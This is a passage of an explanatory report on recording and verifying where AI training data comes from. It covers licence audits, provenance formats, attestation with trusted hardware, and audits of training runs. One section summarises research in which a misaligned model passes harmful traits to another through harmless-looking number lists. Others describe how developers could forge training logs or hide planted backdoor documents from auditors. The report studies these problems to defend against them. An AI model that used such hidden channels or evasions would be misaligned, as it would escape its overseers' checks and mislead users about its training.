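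Some of the headline figures need careful reading. Mahari and colleagues report that 66% of the Hugging Face licences they analysed were in the wrong category, but most of these entries were blank rather than false. They also classed OpenAI's terms of use, which account for 12.3% of the licences they recorded, as a non-commercial licence. Those terms forbid using the output of OpenAI's models to develop competing models, and it is disputed whether they bind people who didn't generate the text themselves.

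The audit also accepted creators' own statements. Mahari and colleagues point out that dataset creators often compile text that other people wrote, and may not own the rights they claim to license. The vet's page could therefore carry a licence that the university group did choose but had no power to grant.

Volunteers read about 500 academic papers to find out where the datasets' text came from. Wikipedia was the most common source, but for 7% of the datasets they could determine only that the text came from web pages, which the creators had not identified.

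Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) extended the group's earlier audit to other media, tracing text, speech and video datasets back to their source material. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used ones carried non-commercial restrictions. A developer who checks only the final dataset's licence would miss most of those restrictions.

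### Formats for recording origin

Several formats now standardize how this information is recorded. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset's files, columns, licence and source in a machine-readable form. The format has become common because hubs such as Hugging Face generate Croissant files automatically. But the software copies the licence that the uploader entered, so if the uploader wrongly entered "MIT", the Croissant file will also list "MIT".

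The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, produced the Data Provenance Standards for businesses that buy or exchange data. The standards cover the data's source, its history and the uses its supplier permits. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, can now list datasets as components. SPDX has fields for how the data was collected and processed, and CycloneDX has fields for its owner and the people responsible for managing it. RAND's *Data Provenance*, part of a security guide, lists CycloneDX's version for machine learning among the available tools.

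C2PA is an industry coalition whose standard attaches signed histories, called manifests, to photographs and videos. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the method to AI. A text dataset has no room for an embedded manifest, so its publisher puts the manifest in a separate file, with a list of addresses and digests if the dataset has many parts. A model's manifest can list the training dataset as an "ingredient", and a fine-tuned model's manifest can list both the base model and the fine-tuning data.

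| Format | Who writes the claim | What an outsider can test |
|---|---|---|
| Croissant | The publisher, or a hub using the publisher's entries | Whether the files match any digests given; not the licence or source |
| Data Provenance Standards | The data's supplier | Little without access to the data and the supplier's contracts |
| SPDX and CycloneDX dataset fields | Whoever compiles the bill of materials, often the seller of the product | Digests, if the files are available; not the account of how people collected the data |
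| C2PA manifest | The party that signs it | The signature and digests; not events before the signing |

C2PA notes that SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned and suggests protecting them with a C2PA signature. But its guidance goes too far when it describes a model trained on C2PA-protected data and software as ready to make "secure predictions", because a signature doesn't show that the data was accurate when it was signed. For example, the university group could sign its goat dataset with the wrong dose already in it.

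Photographs are a partial exception to the last row of the table. Some cameras sign a picture as they take it, so the record of its origin can begin before any website publishes it, but ordinary web text has no equivalent.

Testing a claim about origin requires evidence from outside the record. If the record gives an address and a date, a checker can look for the same page in another organisation's archive. RAND similarly recommends validating data against several sources. For purchased data, the checker can ask the named supplier. Better still, the supplier can sign the digest when it delivers the files, so that anyone making a false claim about their origin would need the supplier's help or its key. None of the formats ensures that these checks are done, but a format that includes addresses, dates and digests makes them possible.

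### Apache Sourcelume

Apache Sourcelume is a recent attempt to link records about datasets to records about models. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, made it a top-level project in August 2026 (*The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects*, 2026). *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes its progress as of November.

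Sourcelume has a format for describing a dataset's origin, licence and chain of custody, and a registry that stores these descriptions and supplies them to other software. Nierbeck and Goodyear want producers to publish claims in a common form under stable identifiers, so that others can find, compare and count them. They stress that the project doesn't certify anything or decide whether a licensing claim is true.

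The project started with the dataset record, which it tried on DFM Mímir, a training corpus from the Danish Foundation Models project, one dataset at a time. The project took the information from tables in the corpus's own report, so the exercise showed that the format could hold a real corpus's records but did not independently check where the texts came from.

The second type, the training record, began with a user who asked whether software could retrieve a model's provenance in structured form. The model's producer publishes the record, which refers to dataset records by their identifiers and gives the number of tokens from each dataset and its share of the total. The producer also marks the disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed. An invented and simplified record for the farmers' assistant might contain:

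```
disclosure    partial
datasets      animal-care-qa    6 million tokens    60%
              farm-manuals      2 million tokens    20%
```

If the shares refer to all the training data, a reader can see that the company has left out 20%, or 2 million tokens. The reader can also check the licences in the dataset records. If the record for farm-manuals gives its size as 1 million tokens, the company either used it twice or made a mistake. If somebody later finds a wrong dose in animal-care-qa, a search of the registry would find every model whose producer had declared that dataset.

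An outsider has to trust the producer's list of datasets, even one marked "complete", as with a bill of materials. If the producer omits a dataset and adjusts the remaining shares to add up to 100%, the omission doesn't show. Each dataset's identifier also needs to resolve to a fixed digest.

Nierbeck and Goodyear consider "undisclosed" useful because an honest refusal also gives buyers information. A buyer who requires disclosure can reject the model at once instead of searching its documentation. But the three values don't distinguish what a producer withholds from what it doesn't know, as CISA recommends for software. Nierbeck and Goodyear write that model producers "know exactly what they trained on", but at best producers know exactly which files they used. The company in the goat example knows which dataset it used but doesn't know that a vet wrote part of it. It could honestly choose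 "complete" for a record that traces the data only to the university group.

The project demonstrates the training record with a tiny model and a public sample repository, so that others can watch the record being created. This is a sensible way to explain a format, but training a tiny model probably doesn't involve most of the difficulties of keeping a record for a large one, such as data that another project has already processed or a data mix that changes during training. A harder test will be whether a large developer publishes such a record.

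OpenWALDO, which Rocky Linux founder Gregory Kurtzer launched in August 2026, would reduce the number of records that each developer has to write. According to the press release *Rocky Linux founder Gregory Kurtzer builds OpenWALDO* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), volunteers will build a shared corpus with a bill of materials linking sources and licences to training runs and finished models. Developers could start from this corpus and add their own private data. One correction will improve the record for everyone who uses the corpus, according to the release. An unnoticed error would spread just as widely, so the project's value will depend on how carefully its volunteers check new sources.

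### Data without a public source

Some training data has no web address, such as a newspaper archive that a laboratory licenses. The contract may forbid the laboratory to reveal the price, the contents or even the newspaper's name. The two parties can still keep good evidence of the data's origin if the newspaper signs a list of the delivered files' digests and the laboratory stores it with the contract. An auditor bound by confidentiality can then compare the list with the training files. The public would have to accept the auditor's word, and even where a law requires a public summary of training data, the summary may not identify the deal.

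For labels and example answers, the contractor can also record in its signed delivery note which worker wrote each item, using code numbers instead of names. If one worker's answers turn out to be careless or malicious, the laboratory can remove them all. But the contractor may not know how the workers produced their answers. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that between 33% and 46% of them had used a language model. The study was small and covered a single task, but it shows how the label "human-written" can be false even when the contractor and the laboratory are honest.

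When a company trains on conversations with its own chatbot, its logs record who submitted each message but not who wrote the text. A user may have pasted in a colleague's email or a chapter of a novel. Outsiders can't examine the logs, because publishing them would expose the users. The company could keep a coded account number with each conversation, which would let it remove one person's data on request or find everything a group of suspicious accounts submitted.

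### Text written by other models

Developers also train models on text generated by other models. Among the datasets Mahari and colleagues examined, 45.5% of those restricted to non-commercial or academic use were synthetic, compared with less than 14% of the rest. Many of the synthetic datasets came from commercial services whose terms limit how developers may use the output, which is one reason to record which model generated the text.

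Developers also need to know the origin of training data to protect model quality. In model collapse, models trained on other models' output get worse with each generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that this happened when synthetic data replaced the original data in each generation, but that adding synthetic data to the original data avoided it. GlobeNewswire's release on OpenWALDO warns of model collapse but makes it sound inevitable. To control the mixture, a developer needs to know which texts are synthetic.

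The security reason is that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed any output that contained anything except numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on these lists. The original model chose the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time, while the fine-tuned copy chose it more than 60% of the time.

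Harmful traits spread in the same way. When the researchers generated the numbers with a model they had trained to misbehave, the copy trained on those numbers gave harmful answers to some unrelated questions. This happened even though the researchers had also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, so a person checking the dataset would have found only harmless lists of numbers.

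The effect appeared when the two models shared the same starting weights, or very similar ones, and mostly vanished when they came from different families. In a follow-up study later in 2025, Schrodi and colleagues found that small changes, such as rewording the prompts, were usually enough to suppress it. These experiments used fine-tuning on data from a single model, so they don't show how much a trait would spread through a large corpus of mixed origin.

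Inspecting the text of a synthetic dataset is not always enough. If a laboratory discovers a hidden fault in one of its models, it needs to find every dataset that model generated and every model it trained on those datasets. It should first check the models built on the same base model as the faulty one. To do this, the laboratory needs a record of the exact model that generated each synthetic dataset, that model's base, the prompts and the date.

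Identifying the exact weights is harder for a customer using a hosted model. The customer usually sees only a name, which may stay the same when the provider replaces the weights. Unless the provider reports a version or digest with each answer, the customer can record only the name and the time of the request.

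## How can a record show that a given dataset produced a given model?

Suppose a laboratory publishes a clean corpus and a model, and signs the digest of each. Even if both signatures are valid and nobody has changed a file, the laboratory could have trained the model on a different corpus, or on the clean one plus a few thousand planted documents. The digests don't link the model to the corpus, and nobody can reliably tell from the weights which files the training software read.

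If a laboratory signs a statement that the dataset produced the model, a sceptic still has to trust the laboratory. Unless someone repeats the training or proves mathematically that it happened as claimed, the sceptic needs a record of the run from a source the laboratory doesn't control, such as a training platform that somebody else operates or a processor that reports which program it is running.

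### A platform that writes the record

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a platform they built at Ghent University and the research centre imec. It trains models for its users and writes a signed bill of materials for each one. A job goes through these steps:

1. The developer uploads a dataset, a model file and settings, such as the number of epochs (passes through the data). The developer can't log in to the training machines or submit a program.
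2. A scheduler gives the job to a worker, which downloads the files and trains the model in an isolated container, using the platform's own code.
3. The worker records the software environment, including the container image and the resources the job used.
4. It computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs and outputs and lists them in an in-toto link, a signed record of what went into one step and what came out.
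5. It writes a bill of materials in the CycloneDX format, signs it, and uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to.

Anyone with the platform's public key can check the bill of materials and the link. A buyer who has only the dataset can submit it with the link to check whether the job used that dataset. The record is good evidence because the program that trained the model also wrote the record, and the developer controlled neither the program nor the signing key.

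This guarantee depends on banning custom code, because a developer who could run a script on the worker could train on other data and write a false record. The platform therefore offers only approved workflows in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, for classification and regression on tables and images. Laboratories that train language models write much of their own software and change it often, so the platform's staff would have to review each change. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that the ban restricts developers, and call the system a proof of concept that isn't ready for production.

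They also describe the attacks they expect. A model file in the Keras format can contain code that runs when somebody loads it, so the worker loads it in a safe mode inside the container. An attacker who got around the safe mode and escaped from the container could still corrupt the run. The prototype signs every record with the same key, so if that key were stolen, all the records would be in doubt. The platform checks the structure of a dataset but not whether its contents are malicious, so it doesn't catch poisoned data.

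On one computer with a consumer graphics card, generating the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. Extra epochs did not add time because they reuse the same files, but the time would presumably grow with the size of the dataset.

### Hardware that reports what it is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor. Other software on the machine can't read or change the memory inside it, not even the operating system or the hypervisor, which divides a server into virtual machines. Intel sells two versions. SGX protects part of one application, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine.

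In remote attestation, the hardware proves to a remote party which program is inside the TEE. When the program starts, the processor computes a digest of its code, called a measurement. The processor can later sign this measurement, along with a small amount of data from the program, using a key that never leaves the protected hardware. The manufacturer certifies that the key belongs to a genuine processor.

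If the program trains a model, it can put the digests of the dataset and the weights into that data. A simplified and invented report might contain:

```
program      5f02…    (training program, version 3)
dataset      9a41…
settings     c3d8…
weights      55dc…
signature    from a key that the processor's maker has certified
```

A buyer's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the program's measurement with a list of acceptable ones, and compares the other digests with the files. The buyer doesn't need to see the dataset, so the laboratory can keep it secret.

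The measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that it reports its training data accurately. A program written to report one dataset and train on another would still get a valid signature. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measured program. This is easier than auditing a training run, because one review covers every run of the same version.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to training. It runs ordinary Python code and the PyTorch machine-learning library inside SGX. When the code opens an input file, the system hashes the file while reading it into protected memory, so nobody can swap the file between hashing and use. After training, the hardware signs digests of the dataset, model architecture, training settings and weights.

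Similar reports can show a model's accuracy on a named test set, or the proportion of women in the training data. A buyer can combine reports that contain the same digest for the weights. Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates from trusted organisations for facts that a computer can't calculate, such as who collected the data.

In tests on six small models, hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time. This figure excludes the overhead of the TEE itself, because the baseline was the same training already running inside SGX. It also excludes the slowdown from training without a graphics processor, which SGX does not cover. The larger text model had only 2 million weights and took two and a half days to train.

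### Atlas: a chain of records

A model usually goes through several steps, often at different companies. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, propose a system that links the records of these steps. The three work at Intel Labs, part of the company that makes TDX. Their design has four main components:

- **An attestation client** runs at the company that processes the data or trains the model. It hashes every file that enters or leaves a step, monitors the work, and signs a record with a key generated in the TEE.
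- **A provenance chain** connects the records. Each one includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a buyer can follow a model back to the preparation of its data.
- **A transparency log** stores the records in an append-only Merkle tree, together with the known good digests of files and software.
- **A verification service** checks each input before a step uses it. It checks the signers and digests, then the hardware reports, and finally the chain, going as far back as the user's policy requires.

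Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype for Kubeflow, software that runs machine-learning jobs as a series of steps. The client runs in a separate container beside the training job and writes its records as C2PA manifests. The log is an extended version of Sigstore's. To simplify the prototype, they put the verification service in the client's container. This means it runs at the company whose work it checks, so an outside buyer would want to run a separate verification service.

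Spoczynski and colleagues tried the prototype on two fine-tuning jobs. One adapted BERT, a language model often used to classify text, and the other adapted BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Attestation added less than 8% to training time, mostly for writing manifests. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to half. They call these results preliminary and plan more extensive tests.

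The main technical gap was that the prototype's TEE covered the central processor but not the graphics processor (GPU), where nearly all training of large models takes place. Spoczynski and colleagues expected GPUs with their own TEEs to fill this gap.

### Larger datasets and GPUs

NVIDIA's H100 and newer B200 processors have such TEEs. The GPU signs a report of its firmware and configuration, then exchanges encrypted data with a protected virtual machine on the CPU. *OTRO* (2026) names Meta, Microsoft and Google among the companies building production systems on this hardware, but to run finished models, not to train them.

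*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends Laminator to language models, using an H100 and Intel TDX. A large dataset doesn't fit in protected memory, so it has to stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner can alter it at any time. The system therefore hashes each record together with its number as the training software reads it, and multiplies the result into a running product. As with the sums in lattice hashing, the order doesn't affect the result. If somebody replaces a record, or serves record 8 when the software requests record 7, the product will be wrong.

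Hashing each record raised the time to train GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on a collection of novels from 401 minutes to 425. Fine-tuning models with up to 8 billion weights took at most 2.3% longer with hashing. Hashing slowed lighter work more, because it takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record regardless of what the software does with the record afterwards. For example, calculating statistics about the novels took 577 minutes instead of 332.

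At that speed, hashing the assumed corpus in sequences of about 1,000 tokens would take 10,000 hours on one processor core, or 10 hours on 1,000 cores. This is a small amount of computation compared with a training run that lasts weeks on a thousand GPUs.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured how much the TEE itself slows training on a server with eight B200s. For a model with 41 billion weights, each training step took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 without, a slowdown of 13%. A second model of similar size, which uses only some of its weights for each token, slowed by 11%. All of the delay came from encrypting traffic between GPUs. With 8-bit numbers, which make the arithmetic faster, encryption took up a larger share of each step and the slowdown rose to 24%.

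The largest runs use many servers. Ai2 used 1,024 GPUs for Olmo 3, which would fill 128 machines if each held eight. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, but they explain why NVIDIA's protected mode makes it harder. A GPU normally sends data straight to the network card. Protected mode blocks this, so the data has to go through the CPUs at both ends, over an encrypted connection that carries about 10 GB per second. A newer standard, TDISP, would let the network card join the protected area, but the hardware and drivers Asad and Grunseid used did not yet support it.

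The records also become more complicated when training is spread across several machines. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could report a total for its own part of the dataset, and the buyer's software could multiply these totals together. They leave proofs of distributed training to future work, including what happens if one machine is corrupted.

Many laboratories have older GPUs without TEEs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a workaround for a kind of training that adds random noise to protect individuals' privacy. A TEE on the central processor generates the noise and updates the model, while an ordinary GPU does the heavy calculations. The TEE repeats a random sample of these calculations to detect false results from the GPU.

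### When the developer owns the machines

AIBoMGen gives no protection against a dishonest developer who runs the platform, because the operator holds the signing key and can sign a record linking any dataset to any model. Vandendriessche and colleagues intend the platform to be a neutral third party, and suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it. Laboratories would then have to give the operator their corpus and weights, and many would refuse.

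TEEs are designed for a situation closer to this one. Duddu and colleagues assume that the developer controls everything on the machine, including the operating system, except the TEE. Such a developer can stop a run or refuse to publish its report, but can't use software alone to forge one.

A developer with physical access to the machine is harder to guard against. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that TEEs are designed to resist software attacks, so users also have to trust whoever protects the hardware from physical tampering. *OTRO* describes TEEs as protecting against physical attacks too. Memory encryption helps against someone who removes a memory chip and reads it, but it would be unwise to assume that it stops a well-funded laboratory with months of access to its own servers. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model, and so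 do Chantasantitam and colleagues, who mention devices placed between the processor and its memory. A developer that extracted a signing key from one processor could produce false reports without training anything.

Renting the machines from a cloud company reduces this risk, because the developer then has no physical access. The buyer has to trust the cloud company to guard the hardware and not to collude with the developer. That trust may be reasonable when the developer is small, but independent hosting is harder to arrange for a large laboratory that owns its cluster or rents from one of its investors.

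No design forces a developer to publish every run. A laboratory could train one model on clean data inside a TEE, train another on stolen data elsewhere, and offer customers the second model with the first one's report. A customer who has the weights would see that their digest doesn't match the one in the report. A customer who can only send questions to the laboratory's servers would need another report showing which weights produced each answer.

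### When the data loader reads something else

A data loader is the part of the training software that fetches examples. Suppose the laboratory gives the recording software a clean dataset to hash, but the loader fetches some of its examples from another server.

On AIBoMGen, the loader belongs to the platform and the developer can't change it, but the record has a smaller weakness. In the workflow Vandendriessche and colleagues describe, the worker downloads the dataset, trains on it, and then hashes it. If something altered the worker's copy between the download and the hashing, the recorded digest would match the altered files. The platform could close this gap by also hashing the files before training and comparing the two digests.

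Laminator hashes a file when opening it, which prevents a swap. But it runs in a TEE using a tool called Gramine, whose configuration lists "trusted" files, which Gramine checks, and "allowed" files, which the program can read without any check. A developer could put planted documents in an allowed file. The configuration is part of the measured program, so a reviewer who knew to look for this could see it.

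Atlas hashes whole files. Chantasantitam and colleagues object that training software reads records from the disk in random order, long after the file was hashed, and the machine's owner could change them in between. Their system instead hashes each record as the software reads it. As with Sentry's sums, the total matches only if the software reads every record exactly once. They suggest a Merkle tree for runs that skip or repeat records, though each record then takes longer to check.

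Record-by-record hashing covers only the data that goes through the measured loader. If the training script also reads data another way, the total for the official dataset will still be correct. The remedy is again to review the program, or to block its access to the network and unlisted files.

### When the run restarts

When a training run restarts, the recording software treats the checkpoint as starting weights, although training on earlier data has already changed those weights.

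A dishonest developer can exploit this even without a crash. AIBoMGen lets developers upload an existing model and continue training it. A developer could train a model on pirated books elsewhere, upload it, and train it for one more epoch on a licensed dataset. The bill of materials would accurately list the uploaded model, the licensed dataset and the result, but a hurried reader might conclude that the licensed dataset produced the whole model. The starting weights therefore need their own record, as do any earlier weights they were trained from, back to a run that began with random numbers.

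A buyer using AIBoMGen would have to trace these links by hand, looking for an earlier job whose output has the same digest as the uploaded model. Vandendriessche and colleagues list automatic linking as future work. Atlas was designed for such chains. Its client maps datasets to checkpoints and checkpoints to finished models, and each record includes the hashes of the records before it. This makes Atlas the best fit for a run with many restarts, though its two fine-tuning jobs were much simpler than a weeks-long pre-training run.

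Laminator and the later system for language models sign one report at the end of an operation. If the machine crashes after nine days, the TEE loses everything in its memory, including its running total for the data. The developer could split the record at the checkpoints, as with SLSA, but the TEE would also have to save its running total with each checkpoint. Otherwise, the examples the model trained on after the last checkpoint would be counted twice when the software repeated them.

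Restarts also let a developer choose between outcomes. They could return to the same checkpoint five times, try a different data mix each time, and publish only the chain of records for the model they preferred. This is often legitimate, and every record in that chain would be true. To learn about the other four attempts, an auditor would need a log that received each record as the run produced it.

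### From a record to a decision

A company that downloads models needs a rule for acting on these records. Tan and colleagues propose a promotion gate, a check that every model or dataset must pass before the company uses it for training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate compares the supplier's claims with the evidence, then allows the file, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine. It also records the reasons for its decision.

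Tan and colleagues divide the claims into two groups. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware, and the run's times and logs. Release claims cover the file's identity and format, any code inside it, scan and test results, and the permissions it needs, such as network access.

The table applies their scheme to a hospital that is considering a model. The rules are an illustration, since each organisation would set its own:

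| Claim | Evidence the gate requires | Decision if the evidence is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier released these weights | Signature from the expected signer and matching digests | Block if a digest differs; quarantine if there is no signature |
| The weights came from dataset 9a41… | Report from an accepted platform or TEE that names both digests | Quarantine if only the supplier signed the claim |
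| The starting weights were random, or came from a recorded run | Report for each earlier stage | Quarantine |
| Loading the file can't run hidden code | Check of the file format and a scan | Block until the supplier repackages the file |
| The model passed the supplier's tests | Test report that names the digest of these weights | Quarantine and repeat the tests |

The second row is stricter than the scheme Tan and colleagues describe, in which suppliers sign training claims with Sigstore and attach them to the model's digest. A supplier can sign a false claim about its data, so the gate has to check that the signer observed the run before treating the link between data and model as proven.

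Their one worked example concerns a simpler problem. A team downloads a checkpoint and tokenizer from a public hub. The files are unsigned, and their format allows code to run on loading. The gate scans and quarantines the files, then issues a report with instructions to obtain a signed version or repackage them in a safer format. If the company has a sandbox, an isolated machine for testing suspicious files, it can load the model there. If loading triggers an unexpected attempt to contact an outside server, the gate would block the model.

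Tan and colleagues propose the gate in a short position paper and report no measurements. They plan to test it on known malicious files from Hugging Face, on models with deliberate backdoors, and on a copy of an attack that tricked PyTorch users into installing a malicious package. They also plan to count how often the gate stops harmless files and how often staff ask for exceptions. The number of exception requests may matter most for training records. If few suppliers can provide a report from a platform or TEE, a strict gate will quarantine nearly every model, and staff will soon get used to letting them through.

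## Can training be verified by someone who does not trust the developer?

An outsider who has a model's weights may suspect that the developer lied about the training data. If the developer owns the machines, neither its signature nor a report from trusted hardware is enough to rule this out, so the outsider needs a test that a dishonest developer would fail.

Researchers have tried four approaches. An auditor can repeat the training, look for traces of the data in saved checkpoints, ask for a mathematical proof of the calculation, or compare the finished weights with those of other models. For security, the most worrying case is a laboratory that reports nearly all of its data truthfully but leaves out a few thousand planted documents.

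### Repeating part of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers keep a log detailed enough for somebody else to redo any stretch of a training run. They were thinking mainly of ownership disputes, in which a company could use its log to show that it had done the work of training and the thief had not. The log contains:

- the weights, saved at regular intervals
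- a list of the examples used at each step, with their hashes
- settings such as the learning rate

The developer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and can publish it with a timestamp. If the dataset is confidential, the developer can withhold the examples until the verifier asks for them. Because the log already contains the examples' hashes, the developer can't later invent examples that match the log.

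The verifier begins with the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test compares them with the distribution they supposedly came from. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs its own log. For each pass through the data, the verifier then picks the intervals in which the weights changed most. It loads the checkpoint at the start of each one, trains on the listed examples, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a valid log by a condition that, in simplified form, every recorded step must meet:

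```
distance(next recorded weights, retrained weights)  ≤  tolerance
```

The tolerance allows for small differences between the developer's hardware and the verifier's. Checking only the largest changes saves computing time, and Jia and colleagues expected a forged log to contain at least one suspiciously large change. They argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training the model.

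The training log also takes up a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of the larger Olmo 3 model takes up 64 GB, so a log with 1,000 checkpoints would take up 64 TB, slightly more than the 60 TB corpus assumed earlier.

### Forging the log

Other researchers soon described ways to forge a log with less computation. In one attack by Zhang and colleagues, the forger chooses starting weights and records points on a straight line from them to the stolen model's weights as checkpoints. The forger then alters the training examples until training on them barely changes the weights. Because the recorded steps are also tiny, retraining from one checkpoint always produces weights within the tolerance of the next.

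In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that this attack was easy to stop. On one image dataset, it relied on checkpoints 100 steps apart and a tolerance of 10%, but the verifier chooses these settings. When the researchers reduced both by a factor of ten, the attack failed.

Fang and colleagues developed attacks that work across different settings and need a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks did. For example, if the verifier checks the steps with the largest changes, a forger can control which steps are checked. Choosing steps at random would fix this, but the verifier would still have to decide how much mismatch to tolerate when repeating a step. Nobody has a precise model of how hardware noise affects training, so a verifier can't choose a tolerance that reliably accepts honest steps and rejects false ones. Fang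 and colleagues concluded that a provably robust version would require a better understanding of how deep learning works. Two years later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robustness to such attacks as a task for future research.

### Making an exact repeat possible

If repeated training gave exactly the same weights, the verifier wouldn't need to allow for differences between runs, and even one undeclared document would almost certainly change the digest of the final weights.

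Rounding is the main obstacle to verifying training by repeating it. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different types of GPU split up long sums differently, so they add the numbers in different orders. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that fixing the software settings made repeated runs identical on one type of GPU, but the weights still diverged across different types.

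An auditor who repeats the training on different hardware may get slightly different results. To remove these differences, the trainer and auditor can both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the output of each layer to 32 bits. This usually works because the differences affect only the last few digits, but it fails when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer's GPU gives 2.4999 and the auditor's gives 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers produces 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor copies that choice when the two results fall on opposite sides of the boundary.

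The auditor repeats the training, and then the trainer and auditor each hash their checkpoints and build a Merkle tree from the digests. If the roots match, the runs match. If they differ, the two parties search down the tree, halving the range at each step, until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge with little computing power can then repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to see who is right. The method is "optimistic" because the audit happens only when a client suspects something.

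Srivastava and colleagues tested the method by training an image classifier with 23 million weights and fine-tuning GPT-2, which has 117 million. The weights matched exactly for every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU. The trainer's work took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. They also list the delay from higher-precision calculation as a limitation.

Scaling this up would be hard. The rounding log for one step of GPT-2 took about 20 MB, 1/140 of the space needed to save the weights at every step. But each step covered only 512 tokens, so the log took about 40 KB per token. At that rate, the log for the assumed corpus of 15 trillion tokens would fill about 600 petabytes, or 10,000 times as much space as the corpus, even for a model as small as GPT-2. Nearly all of this space would be wasted, since the auditor used only about 20 entries per step.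 Rounding more coarsely eliminated the corrections in these tests and hardly affected the models' performance, though it slowed training. If that also worked for large models, the log might be unnecessary.

The auditor would still have to pay for a second training run, at least $2.75 million for the larger Olmo 3 model at the rental prices quoted earlier. The auditor would also need the data, the settings and any starting weights. Srivastava and colleagues leave to future work both training spread over many machines and what a dishonest trainer could achieve by manipulating the rounding log. They expect the danger from such manipulation to be small, because there are few close cases and the trainer can only choose which way each one rounds.

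### Traces in the checkpoints

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a way to detect, with less computation, when a laboratory lies about its data. This is harder than catching someone who stole a model to avoid the cost of training, because the laboratory has already trained one model and may be willing to spend as much again to support a false account. In their protocol, the laboratory gives the auditor a transcript containing the data in the order of use, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints, and must trust the auditor to keep all of it secret.

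The main test relies on the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this with the loss, a number that is higher when the model predicts a text badly:

```
memorisation of a document  =  average loss on unseen documents
                               − loss on this document
```

Suppose the average loss on unseen documents stays at 3.0. The loss on one training document is 3.0 before the model trains on it, 2.8 just afterwards, and 2.9 a few checkpoints later. Its memorisation, the difference between the average loss and its own, rises from 0 to 0.2 and then falls to 0.1. If the laboratory had invented the checkpoints or trained on something else, the rise would not appear at the point recorded in the transcript. Some documents are easy to predict anyway, so the auditor tests a sample of about 1% of the data between each pair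 of checkpoints.

The protocol also prevents the laboratory from choosing the order of the training data. Before training, the laboratory hashes every document, then hashes the results together with a number it chooses. The final value determines both the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document would produce a completely different order. A forger therefore can't design documents to push the weights in a particular direction at a particular moment, because they don't know when each document will come up. The laboratory has to compute the hashes before the run starts, so this protection can't be added to models that have already been trained.

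Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then simulated several kinds of cheating:

| What the laboratory does | Memorisation test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | Caught: memorisation of earlier data stops abruptly at the join | Sudden jump in the weights |
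| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | Caught: the expected rise is missing | None needed |
| Leaves out 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data in a segment | Flagged as suspicious | Retraining the segment can confirm it |
| Adds undeclared data to a segment: 50% more of the same kind, or 5% of program code | **Missed** | Unusually large change in the weights; retraining the segment confirms it |

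The test misses added data because the auditor can only test documents that the laboratory has declared. In the experiment, a segment between checkpoints held about 490 million tokens, so even the smaller addition came to about 25 million. Choi and colleagues don't give the smallest amount their methods can detect. They concede that the methods would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments and can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. For comparison, 1,000 planted documents of 1,000 tokens each would make up 0.2% of one segment.

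The new tests cost 1.3% as much as the original training, or about $36,000 for the larger Olmo 3 model, plus the cost of retraining any suspicious segments. An auditor without enough GPUs to retrain a segment could ask the laboratory to do it and save checkpoints more often, then apply the same tests to the shorter segments between those checkpoints. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, up to the 1 billion weights tested, but seemed weaker near the end of training. The protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the laboratory doesn't know the data in advance and so can't hash it before the run.

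### Proving the calculation

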